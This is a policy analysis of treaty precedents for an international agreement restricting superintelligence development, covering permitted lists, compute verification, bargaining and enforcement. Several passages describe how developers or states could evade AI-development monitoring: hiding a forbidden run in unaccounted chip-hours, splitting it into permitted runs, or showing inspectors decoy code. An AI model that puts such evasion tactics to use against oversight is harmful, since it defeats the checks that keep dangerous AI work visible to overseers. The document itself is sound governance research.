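States have written default bans into treaties before, and the plainest example concerns waste dumped at sea. The London Convention of 1972 sorted waste by its known hazards. According to IMO's *Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution by Dumping of Wastes*, a page by the UN's shipping agency, members may not dump anything on a black list and need a special permit for anything on a grey list. Everything else needs only a general permit. An unstudied new industrial chemical would be on neither list, so a ship could dump it fairly easily.

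The London Protocol of 1996 reverses this. According to the text in the IEA Database Project, members must prohibit all dumping except for seven kinds of waste, including dredged mud, fish waste and old ships, and even these need a permit. Waste "so poorly characterized" that nobody can properly assess its effects may not go into the sea. The Protocol also has a middle zone like the one in the draft agreement. Each state sets an upper level of harmful substances, above which dumping is normally forbidden, and may set a lower level, below which there is little concern. Waste between the two levels needs closer study.

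The list soon produced a wrongful ban. It did not include carbon dioxide, and the Protocol counts storage under the seabed from ships or platforms as dumping. Power companies that wanted to bury their emissions there could not, although doing so might slow climate change. Members added carbon dioxide to the list in 2006, and the change took effect about three months later. Changing the list takes two-thirds of the members present and voting. A change binds every state after 100 days, except those that have declared they cannot accept it. No single government can therefore keep a harmless waste off the list for everyone else. Under the draft agreement, the United States or China could do that with a training technique.

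Changes to the Protocol's main articles take far longer. Article 6 forbids exporting waste for dumping, which also stopped countries without suitable rock for storing carbon dioxide from shipping it to a neighbour. Members agreed in 2009 to allow carbon dioxide exports, but two-thirds of them have to ratify the change before it takes effect. By 2022 too few had done so, and Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, records that Denmark and the United Kingdom had begun applying it provisionally. Drafters of an AI agreement would do well to use an annex for anything that new science might make outdated.

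A default ban also has to define what it covers. The Protocol does not count placing material in the sea as dumping if the purpose is "other than the mere disposal thereof" and the placement is not contrary to the Protocol's aims. In 2012 a company spread about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate off western Canada, saying it wanted to feed plankton and restore salmon. Whether this was dumping depended on its purpose. A year later the members agreed on rules for such projects, but the rules are amendments to the articles, so they also have to wait for ratification.

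### Who joined the dumping ban

According to the IMO, the 1972 Convention has 87 members and its 1996 Protocol has 56. Some of those 56 never belonged to the Convention, so more than 31 Convention members have stayed out of the Protocol. Verdragenbank's *1996 Protocol to the Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution* lists Argentina, Brazil and the United States as having signed without ratifying. Russia, a member of the Convention, does not appear at all.

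The default ban does not explain the whole difference. The Protocol is 24 years younger, and it also forbids burning waste at sea and exporting it for dumping. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Trash Overboard!* reports that the American government sent the Protocol to the Senate in 2007 and the responsible committee recommended it in 2008. The full Senate has never given its consent. This looks more like neglect than opposition to a permitted list.

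States that joined could limit the ban's effect on them in several ways. New members could ask for up to five years to comply with most of it. South Korea joined in 2009 but kept the option of dumping bauxite residue, a waste from making aluminium, until the end of 2015. Warships are exempt, and so is dumping that is the only way to save lives. When China ratified in 2006, it accepted the default ban on condition that arbitrators could hear a dispute, including one about what the ban covers, only with its written consent.

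### Chemicals and germs with two uses

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. A list of permitted chemicals would not work, because industry uses thousands of toxic chemicals and constantly invents new ones. Instead, every toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

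The Convention also has lists of chemicals, called schedules, which mainly set out what governments must declare and inspectors must check. A poison is not legal just because it is missing from them. Chlorine is not listed because waterworks everywhere use it, yet the Convention's inspectors could still conclude that Syrian forces had broken the ban by dropping it on towns. The nerve agent that poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018 was not listed either. Using it as a weapon was already illegal when members added its chemical family to the schedules in 2019.

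The quantity test gives inspectors something to measure. A laboratory testing gas masks might plausibly need a few grams of nerve agent, but not fifty tonnes. For the most dangerous chemicals, the Convention also limits each country to one tonne for research, medicine and protection. A quantity test might suit the scan-reading team, whose work would count as medical as long as its experiments were no larger than a scan reader needs.

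The limits of a permitted purpose can also be unclear. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to overpower hostage-takers, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia could call this law enforcement, a purpose the Chemical Weapons Convention permits. In 2021 the convention's members decided, against Russian opposition, that police may not spray chemicals of this kind. Until then the question was open, and governments that wanted such gases could develop them.

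The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 uses a similar test. States may not hold germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. In principle, this puts the burden of proof on whoever holds them. But the treaty has no inspectorate to ask for the justification, only voluntary consultations and, since 1987, an exchange of information. The Soviet Union signed it and then built a secret weapons programme with tens of thousands of employees. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than sixty people, Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and it was 1992 before Russia admitted that the military was responsible.

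Purpose tests also cause trouble between states that mean to comply. In 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built copies of a Soviet germ bomblet to learn how it spread its contents. The American government described the work as defensive. But the Biological Weapons Convention also bans equipment designed to use germs for hostile purposes, and it makes no exception for building such equipment to study it. A rival who found the bomblet could hardly know why it was built. AI researchers who train a deceptive model to study deception would face the same suspicion.

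### Missiles that look alike

American and Soviet arms control negotiators usually avoided questions of purpose. They knew that a satellite could photograph a missile but not the warhead inside it, so they wrote rules about things the other side could observe.

SALT II, signed in 1979, limited each side to 1,200 launchers for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. A missile that can carry six warheads looks the same from above when it carries one, so once a state had tested a type of missile with several such warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. The Soviet Union had tested some types both ways, so the single-warhead versions of those types also counted toward the limit. At some Soviet bases, silos for an older single-warhead missile closely resembled those for the new six-warhead one, and the Soviet Union agreed to count all of them toward the limit.

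The treaty let states avoid overcounting bombers. A state could exempt some aircraft of a type that carried long-range cruise missiles if they had visible functional differences showing that they could not perform that mission. A different coat of paint would not be enough. A hospital's computing cluster could be exempted in the same way if its chips had connections too slow for training large models.

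The US Senate never approved SALT II, though both sides roughly kept its limits until 1986. The INF Treaty of 1987, which did enter into force, went further by banning all ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. The concern was nuclear war in Europe, but the treaty deliberately covered conventional missiles too, because inspectors would otherwise have had to establish what was inside every cruise missile. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

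The Soviet total included a missile called the Oka, which could fly only 400 km according to Soviet figures. The Americans doubted this, and Mikhail Gorbachev gave up the whole type to get the treaty. Soviet generals resented the decision long afterward. If the Soviet figure was right, the Soviet Union knowingly accepted a wrongful ban.

Before the Senate voted in 1988, the two governments also confirmed in writing that the ban covered missiles carrying weapons based on future technologies. But they did not anticipate armed drones. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that uses aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and Russia later complained that American armed drones fitted this definition. The United States replied that drones, unlike missiles, return after a flight, but the treaty's text does not make that distinction.

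An exception weakened the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty by letting each side test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from fixed launchers on land. According to American intelligence, Russia used the exception to fly a new missile well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, and then flew the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile one. Each test looked legal on its own, but together they produced a banned weapon. Russia denied that the missile could fly so far, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Developers could split a forbidden AI project the same way, into one permitted run for medicine and another for safety research.

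### "Other physical principles"

The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles, because each side feared that such defences would encourage the other to strike first. It defined such a defence as a system to counter missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. It banned developing, testing or deploying space-based defences of this kind. In an attached statement, the two sides agreed to discuss specific limits on any later systems based on "other physical principles", such as lasers.

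For 13 years the American government read this as a default ban. It took "currently" to mean that the three components were only examples, so space lasers were banned like any other space-based missile defense. It read the attached statement as covering ground-based lasers, which a state could develop but not deploy until both sides agreed.

In 1985 the Reagan administration, which wanted to build a defence in space, announced a new reading of the treaty that permitted what the text had seemed to forbid. Its lawyers argued that if the treaty already covered lasers, the attached statement would be unnecessary. They concluded that the treaty's bans applied only to the kinds of components that existed in 1972, and that the United States could develop and test lasers in space as long as it discussed limits before deploying them.

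Most of the Americans who had negotiated the treaty rejected the new reading. Senator Sam Nunn studied the records and concluded that the Senate had approved the stricter version in 1972. Under pressure, the administration said it would keep to the old reading for the time being, and from 1987 Congress refused to pay for tests that would break it. President Clinton formally returned to the old reading in 1993. The ban held mainly because of American senators. The Soviet Union protested but had no court that could settle the dispute.

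The draft agreement's phrase "described in this Agreement" could lead to the same dispute over a new method of developing superintelligence. A sentence forbidding unlisted methods until the parties agree otherwise would make such a dispute much less likely.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

Under the ABM Treaty, new early-warning radars had to be on the edge of a country and face outward, because a large radar in the interior could help guide a missile defence. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory.

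The treaty limited this kind of radar by its power multiplied by the area of its antenna. But radars for tracking objects in space were exempt, and the Soviet Union said this was one. Much the same equipment could have served either purpose. The Americans disputed the claim, citing the radar's position and angle, but the Soviet government kept building. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, did not admit until October 1989 that the radar openly violated the treaty. Soviet planners had apparently chosen the site largely because building in the Arctic would have cost more.

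If the treaty had not exempted radars used for space tracking, the first satellite photograph would have been enough to show that the radar was a violation. The treaty would also have banned some harmless radars. An AI agreement that exempts medical training runs above its size limit would, like the treaty, avoid banning some harmless activity, but it would need inspectors who can tell a medical run from any other.

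### How small is a nuclear explosion?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but deliberately does not define a nuclear explosion. Weapons laboratories wanted to continue very small tests, and the nuclear powers could not agree on a limit. The United States suggested the equivalent of about two kilograms of TNT, Russia ten tonnes, and France more than a hundred tonnes. In 1995 France and the United States came out in favor of a zero limit, which avoided the dispute over numbers.

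States can still interpret the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's zero-yield standard differently. The American government takes it to ban any self-sustaining chain reaction, even one that releases less energy than a firework, but to allow experiments in which the reaction dies out. In 2019 the head of an American military intelligence agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to this standard, which Russia denied. Neither side could prove its case, because a test with a yield equivalent to a few kilograms of TNT inside a steel container is practically invisible to seismic stations abroad. The treaty has still not entered into force, because nine of the 44 states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it or, like Russia in 2023, have withdrawn their ratification. In October 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and soon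 afterwards accused Russia and China of testing in secret.

Leaving out the definition made the treaty easier to sign, but it also gave governments a reason to suspect each other later. Leaving "training" undefined in an AI treaty could cause the same dispute, since a developer can improve a finished model in many small steps that may or may not count as training.

### When states accepted a ban that was too broad

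States accepted overbroad rules most readily when they could do without what they gave up. The INF Treaty banned only ground-launched missiles, so its parties could keep missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft. When treaties restricted dumping at sea, most waste could go to a landfill or a treatment plant instead. President Nixon had given up germ weapons before the Biological Weapons Convention banned them, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons. The chemical industry would never have accepted a ban on toxic chemicals, so the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention exempted its normal business from the start.

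The draft agreement follows this pattern by letting people keep the AI they already use, but it offers much less in place of more capable AI. A government that expects the next models to transform its economy or army has no substitute comparable to a missile on a ship. Governments would lose far less by giving up such models if they came to see them as a threat to themselves, as supporters of the draft do.

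It also helped that the missile rules relied on flight tests, silos and ranges, which each side could watch for itself. A training run on thousands of chips is visible enough for a size limit to work the same way. Research on methods is harder to observe, as are germs stored in a freezer.

These treaties suggest several ways to write a ban, and the university team's method for reading chest scans would fare differently under each.

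| Model | A similar rule for AI | The scan-reading team's method |
|---|---|---|
| London Protocol | Every training method is forbidden unless it is on a list | Forbidden until two-thirds of the members add it |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Every training run is forbidden unless its type and size fit a permitted purpose | Allowed in runs no larger than a scan reader needs |
| INF Treaty | Every run above a certain size is forbidden, whatever its purpose | Allowed in small runs, forbidden in large ones |
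| SALT II | A method counts as general-purpose once anybody has used it in a general-purpose model | Allowed until somebody does, then restricted even in hospitals |

Rivals have the least to argue about under the INF model, but it doesn't address methods that make small runs more powerful. The chemical model is the best one for the team, though it requires the most inspection.

These cases are a biased sample, since governments usually blocked bans they found too burdensome before they became treaties. Still, a state can accept a substantial wrongful ban, as the Soviet Union did with the Oka. Gorbachev gave up the missile, which was probably legal, because the treaty also removed American missiles that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. An overbroad rule also binds the rival, including its unclear projects, which a government is least able to judge. Washington might give up some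 harmless training methods if that also stopped Chinese methods it couldn't judge, provided it could verify that they had stopped.

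## Why states hesitate to join, and how far verification helps

Fear that other states will cheat is only one reason a government might refuse to join a default ban on unclear AI activities. The government also has to decide whether the ban is worth what it would give up, agree on terms with its rivals, and let foreign inspectors near its most valuable computers. No higher authority can make it join, and it can usually leave later.

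### The cost of joining

Economists have studied this problem mainly for pollution. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, modelled treaties that no third party can enforce and found that they achieve little when many countries share the resource. Each country does best if the others cut their pollution and it doesn't.

An invented case shows how such a treaty loses most of its members. Ten countries can each give up 10 to make a cut that brings 4 to every country, including the one that makes it. If all ten do it, each gains 40 − 10 = 30. But a country that leaves still gets 36 from the other nine and gives up nothing, so members keep leaving until only three remain. Those three stay because if one left, the other two would each be giving up 10 to receive 8, and they would stop too. With only three members, most of the possible gain is lost.

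A ban on superintelligence differs from this because a single large country outside it could undo it for everybody. A government that expected superintelligence to kill its people would not want to build it, whatever other countries did. The temptation to stay out comes mostly from the unclear activities. A country outside the ban could use new techniques in medium-sized training runs and sell the results, most of them harmless, while members gave up that business. An outsider can therefore gain more when the default ban covers more activities.

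A wider ban can also deter a country whose participation it needs. In another invented example, three major states are considering a ban that protects nobody unless all three join. Each state's safety rises by 20 if the ban covers only the largest training runs, by 40 if it also covers new techniques in medium-sized runs, and by 60 if it covers research on methods too. State A has the most advanced AI industry and gives up the most.

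| What the ban covers | Net gain for A | Net gain for B | Net gain for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest runs | 20 − 10 = 10 | 20 − 8 = 12 | 20 − 5 = 15 |
| New techniques in medium-sized runs as well | 40 − 25 = 15 | 40 − 15 = 25 | 40 − 10 = 30 |
| Research on methods as well | 60 − 65 = −5 | 60 − 25 = 35 | 60 − 15 = 45 |

The widest ban has the largest total gain, 75 compared with 70 for the next one. But it would leave A worse off than no agreement, so A stays out and nobody gains. B and C could solve this by paying A. Moving from the middle ban to the widest one, B and C together gain 25 and A loses 20, so any payment between those amounts would leave all three better off. In practice, A's loss would be hard to agree on because nobody yet knows the value of the activities A would give up, and A's companies would have an incentive to exaggerate it.

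Threats are the alternative to payments. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance, perhaps by restricting trade, but warns that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. The draft agreement relies on such a restriction, under which members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to any country outside it, though outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries. This threat is fairly credible because few companies can make the chips. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. The threat would work much less well against China, which is building its own supply chain, or against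 the United States.

Barrett prefers to divide a difficult problem into separate but linked agreements. For AI, that could mean one agreement on the largest training runs and another on research, so that state A could join the first without accepting the second. But better methods could then make the first agreement useless within a few years.

States keep most of the treaties they sign, and some scholars have concluded that treaties need good management more than punishment. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply that most treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. They compare this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but can still make few mistakes if it switches to easier pieces.

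They illustrate the limits of punishment with two countries that would charge each other tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. Threatening two periods of retaliation is enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent. But even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A default ban on advanced AI would require a very large change in behaviour, so on this view it would need heavy penalties.

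### Bargaining over terms that will last

States that all want an agreement may still fail to reach one. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that they must first settle which of many possible agreements to adopt, then enforce it by threatening to retaliate. An agreement they expect to last is easier to enforce, because a state that cheats has more to lose. But states also have more reason to hold out for better terms, because they would benefit from those terms for longer.

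Imagine a state that would gain 4 a year from its rival's version of an agreement and 6 a year from its own. It can accept the rival's version now. Or it can hold out for a year, gain nothing in the meantime, and accept the rival's version only if the rival has not given in by then. If n years remain and the rival gives in with probability q, holding out is better when

(n − 1)(4 + 2q) > 4n, so q > 2 / (n − 1).

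With three years left, holding out is never worthwhile. With five years, it is worthwhile only if the rival is more likely than not to give in. With 21 years, a chance of just over 10 per cent is enough. Fearon argues that this kind of bargaining explains the early Cold War arms race better than theories that consider only enforcement.

The draft agreement has no end date, and either the United States or China could block later changes, so both would fight hard over the first version. A default ban makes this worse, because a technique missing from the first permitted list might stay forbidden for decades. Each government would want the list to include whatever its own companies do best. An agreement that expired after a few years would make the first version matter less, but governments would be more tempted to cheat as the end approached.

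Fear of a catastrophe could shorten the negotiations. In the calculation above, a year of delay counts as a loss of only 4. If delay also carried a serious risk of disaster, holding out would be much less attractive, but only to a government that believed in the risk.

### Inspections that reveal too much

In principle, states could end all fear of cheating by letting inspectors see everything, but they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to the risk that inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating will also see enough to help their own government win a war or an arms race.

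The theory can be written as a condition for an agreement without inspections. In each period, secret work on a forbidden weapon costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the rival still detects it with probability τ. Let S be the gain that the agreement creates and G the cheat's gain from success. Ignoring interest over time, the agreement can hold only if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

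The left side is the most that a cheat can expect to lose when the rival finds out. With λ = 0.1, S = 10, k = 1 and G = 50, the rival needs at least a one-in-three chance of detecting the work. If G rises to 120, the right side is 11 and the left side cannot exceed 10, so even perfect detection would not deter cheating. A government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting dominance over its rivals would be in roughly that position. G would be negative for a government that expected superintelligence to kill everybody, so its rivals would not need to monitor it.

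Inspections raise τ, but they also give the inspecting state a military advantage, so the inspected state may refuse them. Coe and Vaynman find this in three arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use the findings to help overthrow its government. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker. The most successful agreement of that period limited only large warships, which each side could count through espionage. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons they could monitor from outside.

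Other scholars blame domestic politics for most of these failures. Coe and Vaynman answer that domestic politics gets in the way only because each side refuses inspections thorough enough to convince the other side's hawks that the inspections would deter cheating.

An AI agreement could expose training code and data as well as military secrets. Before a medium-sized training run, a developer would have to show all its code and data to the draft agreement's technical body, which would have to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. Inspectors would not be allowed to take storage devices away, but they could remember a clever method. A permitted list reduces this problem, because a run that uses only listed techniques contains few methods that the other side doesn't already know. The data would still be sensitive, and so would military computers. The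 draft therefore allows more automated checks and fewer visits by foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, though this might make the other side suspicious.

### Civilian and military uses

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines when civilian uses of military technologies hinder arms control. It compares 24 technologies by how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, and by how widely armies and businesses use them.

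| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to an agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements possible with limited inspections |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreements possible with thorough inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space technology: hardly any agreements |

A civilian enrichment plant can look much like a military one, but nuclear technology is still relatively easy to inspect because inspectors who visit a plant learn little about the rest of the country's army and economy. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and that are also used throughout the army and economy. States need thorough inspections of these technologies but cannot safely accept them. Vaynman and Volpe consider only the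 effect of the technology, so a strong political reason to cooperate might still overcome this obstacle.

AI in general belongs in the dead zone, since the same model can write advertisements and help to plan an attack. Very large training runs are more like nuclear technology, because they need thousands of specialised chips that few organisations own. To increase this resemblance, the draft agreement would move AI chips into declared facilities, if possible away from ordinary computers, so that inspectors see less that doesn't concern them. Under a default ban, inspectors also don't have to work out the purpose of a very large run, because it is forbidden whether the developer wants to design drugs or weapons. But the ban also covers smaller projects and research, so inspectors would have to enter many more places, some of them deep in the dead zone.

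### What inspectors could check

Inspectors would have to confirm that the declared chips are doing what their owner reports and that no other large collection of chips exists. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent methods for doing this. They believe each could eventually work by itself, so several together would make up for one another's failures. Their analysis covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) discuss many of the same methods, along with physical inspections and limits on the connections between chips.

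| Method | What it could confirm | How ready it was in 2024–25 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Declared chips stay where they are | Usable immediately | Needs access to the building |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | The groups are not training a model together | Needs minor changes to existing technology | One group may be able to train alone |
| Security features inside chips | What the chips have been doing | Two to five years away for a strong version | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and old chips may need replacing |
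| Devices that read the data passing between chips | The chips did only the declared work | Under two years to design and test one version | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Total chip use matches the declared work | Technical problems still unsolved | Both sides must trust the computer that checks samples |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | There are no hidden chips or projects | Usable with little preparation | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
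| National intelligence agencies | There are no hidden chips or projects | Already in use | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Scher and colleagues take the estimate of two to five years from an earlier study. They had seen no significant progress since it was published in 2024, so they still expected the work to take that long. Baker and colleagues warn that a determined state could probably get around the technical methods until researchers have built and attacked them in trials. An agreement that took effect before then would have to rely on inspectors, informants and spies instead.

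Several of these methods support what is called compute accounting. The owner of a data centre records what its chips did, inspectors rerun a sample of the work to see whether they get the same result, and sensors show whether the recorded work explains all the electricity used. The owner then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

The draft agreement's low limits make verification demanding. The upper limit is 10^24 FLOP, or about 280,000 chip-hours on H100s running at the full speed the draft assumes. A data centre with 10,000 such chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, so its operator could hide a forbidden run in 4 per cent of them. With 100,000 chips, the share falls to 0.4 per cent. A limit a hundred times higher would be much easier to check but would leave a smaller safety margin.

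Slow connections have a similar problem. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips that exchange data quickly within the group but slowly with other chips. Such groups can answer users' questions, but the connections between them are too slow for several groups to train a model together. But a single group of 128 H100s running at full speed could reach the draft's upper limit in about three months, so inspectors would need smaller groups or an additional check.

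Members would have 120 days to list every cluster above the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Smaller undeclared clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings, because few companies make the chips and developers are learning to train one model across many sites.

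A member that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection under Article X of the draft. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year. But every inspection would need the consent of both the United States and China, so either could refuse one on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it. The United States and China would mainly want to inspect each other's sites, so this veto weakens Article X in the most important cases.

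### Permitted lists, and research on ordinary computers

A short permitted list makes an inspector's work easier. Suppose a hospital's code contains an unfamiliar step that reduces the computing needed to train a model that reads medical scans. If the rule forbids methods meant to advance general abilities, the inspector has to judge what the team intended or what the step might do in a much larger model. With a permitted list, the inspector only checks whether the step is on it, and American and Chinese inspectors can reach the same answer without trusting the hospital or each other.

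The list has to describe each technique precisely, because otherwise a developer could pass off a new method as a variant of an old one. A developer could also show inspectors harmless code and run something else. Baker and colleagues describe detecting code and data designed to deceive such checks as an unsolved problem. A longer list would forbid fewer harmless techniques, but it would also give cheats more ways to disguise banned work as permitted.

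Research that needs no large cluster is the hardest to verify. A few people with ordinary computers could look for a better training method or an entirely different approach to AI. They would use little electricity and few special chips, so most of the verification methods in the table would not detect them. The new training method or approach might be detected only when somebody used it in a monitored run, or not at all if it worked on a few chips.

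Article IX of the draft therefore concentrates on the researchers. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track their employment, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. Watching a few hundred people is feasible, but about a million people work for the main chip companies, and tens of millions may know the basics of AI. As AI models do more of the research, there will also be fewer people to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers.

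Former researchers might accept these controls more readily if they had other work. In 1994 governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful jobs, and Scher and colleagues suggest similar incentives for AI. The draft also offers whistleblowers and their families asylum and cancels any contract that forbids them to report a violation. It does not promise them money, partly because governments might see that as paying citizens to betray their country.

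A default ban on research helps a little with verification, because any sign of such work is suspicious, but it also leaves much more to verify. A ban on unclear research can succeed only if someone knows what thousands of university groups are doing, which isn't necessary for a rule against large training runs.

### False alarms

Inspectors who look for rare violations will mostly flag honest sites. Suppose they check 1,000 sites a year, and two of them hide a violation. A test that catches 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest sites would raise about 22 alarms, of which 20 would be false. If the inspectors act only when a second, independent and equally accurate test also flags the site, they can expect about two alarms a year, and about 80 per cent of these will be real. But they will miss 19 per cent of violations instead of 10 per cent.

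Verifiers benefit from combining methods that fail for different reasons, such as power meters and whistleblowers, because two tests that rely on the same manufacturer's chips may both be wrong at once.

Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that a signal of cheating is always correct, so it leaves out false alarms. Yet their own example of Iraq shows how much damage a false alarm can do. The Iraqi government behaved as if it were hiding weapons, and other governments believed it was.

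A default ban prevents some false alarms, because inspectors who find an oversized run don't have to guess whether it was dangerous. But the remaining false alarms do more harm to honest owners, since the technical body could order their chips switched off because of a faulty sensor alone. Owners would tolerate this more easily if somebody compensated them and the technical body had to repeat the test within days.

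### Enforcement at home

A government that signs in good faith still has to make its own companies and officials obey. In China, the central government often leaves enforcement to local officials, who advance their careers by bringing in growth and investment. Under the national air pollution plan that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled air-quality monitors to protect their industries. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A province with a successful AI company would have similar reasons to delay an inspection or soften a safety report.

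Chinese regulators also lack political independence, and they tend to enforce rules in campaigns that follow the Communist Party's priorities. A treaty that required an independent Chinese AI regulator would therefore probably fail. China's civil nuclear regulators are a more encouraging model. They belong to party-led ministries too, but they are technically competent and work with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. An AI agreement could likewise require central inspection teams and regular foreign visits, and offer local officials equipment and training. Strong support from the party leadership might make enforcement more reliable than it is in many democracies, but only while that support lasted.

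In the United States, courts might strike down a ban on publishing research, and companies can lobby Congress to weaken the law that puts the treaty into effect. Baker and colleagues report that American technology lobbyists helped reverse a push for regulation by arguing that strict safety rules would give China the lead. Chinese officials also retreated from stricter proposals because they feared falling behind.

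A default ban gives national officials a simpler rule to enforce, since a company without approval has to stop. But every approval gives officials an opportunity for favouritism. If most of the forbidden projects are harmless, local officials and judges may get used to overlooking violations, and then overlook a dangerous one.

### States outside the leading two

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If China paused too, companies elsewhere might need a couple of years to catch up. The two governments could therefore begin a pause without the rest of the world, but they could not sustain it alone for long.

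Joining would have both benefits and drawbacks for countries other than the United States and China. They could keep using and buying AI chips, and only members of the Executive Council would pay for the agreement's regular budget. Most of these countries have little chance of leading in AI, so they would give up less than the United States or China and would be safer if those two stopped racing. But they would have no veto, American and Chinese officials could question their researchers, and both governments would receive everything the technical body learned about these countries' data centres. The Canadian army probably would not accept this scrutiny, though a Canadian hospital might.

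The draft would cost countries with large chip industries much more than others. It restricts research on better chips and lets the Executive Council cap how many AI chips the world makes, which would directly affect the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. These places also have the most influence, because the agreement cannot track new chips without them. China would not accept Taiwan as a member state, so Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for inspecting Taiwan's nuclear reactors. Taiwan is outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect them through an agreement that includes the United States.

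A default ban probably makes joining harder for countries that hope to catch up. They may suspect that the two leading countries chose the permitted list to suit their own companies and will keep it that way. A guaranteed share in the benefits of approved AI, or a vote on additions to the list, would give them a better reason to join.

### Force against violators

The most contested part of the draft is Article XII, on "Protective Actions". If there is credible evidence that anybody is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to, a member may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or bomb the facility. Countries outside the agreement can be targets too. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, normally after sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker must publicly explain what it is attacking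 and when it will stop, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

Scher and colleagues argue that states would use force in such a case anyway, and that writing this into the agreement makes the threat clearer and allows the agreement to limit the force used. They cite the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These examples show that states take such action, but not that it is legal or effective. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend this to an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer to a training run that might become dangerous. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of a country that never signed it, so a non-member that was bombed would be free to treat the strike as an act of war.

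The default ban makes Article XII riskier. Because the draft presumes that any unauthorised run above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, even a secret drug-design project could give another state legal grounds for an attack. The proportionality requirement should prevent such an attack, but the attacking state judges the evidence first and the Executive Council reviews it only afterwards. If the attacker were the United States or China, it could veto a finding against itself.

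Those two countries are also the least likely targets. Neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war, so in practice the threat would apply mainly to weaker countries, whether or not they had joined.

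## Confidence-building measures between rival states since 1963

Governments that will not open their data centres to foreign inspectors may still accept smaller steps, such as a hotline or advance notice of military exercises. These confidence-building measures reduce suspicion between states without limiting what they may possess. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) recommends them partly because governments can start small and turn them into formal rules later. Rival states have tried many such measures since 1963, but only some were followed by formal rules.

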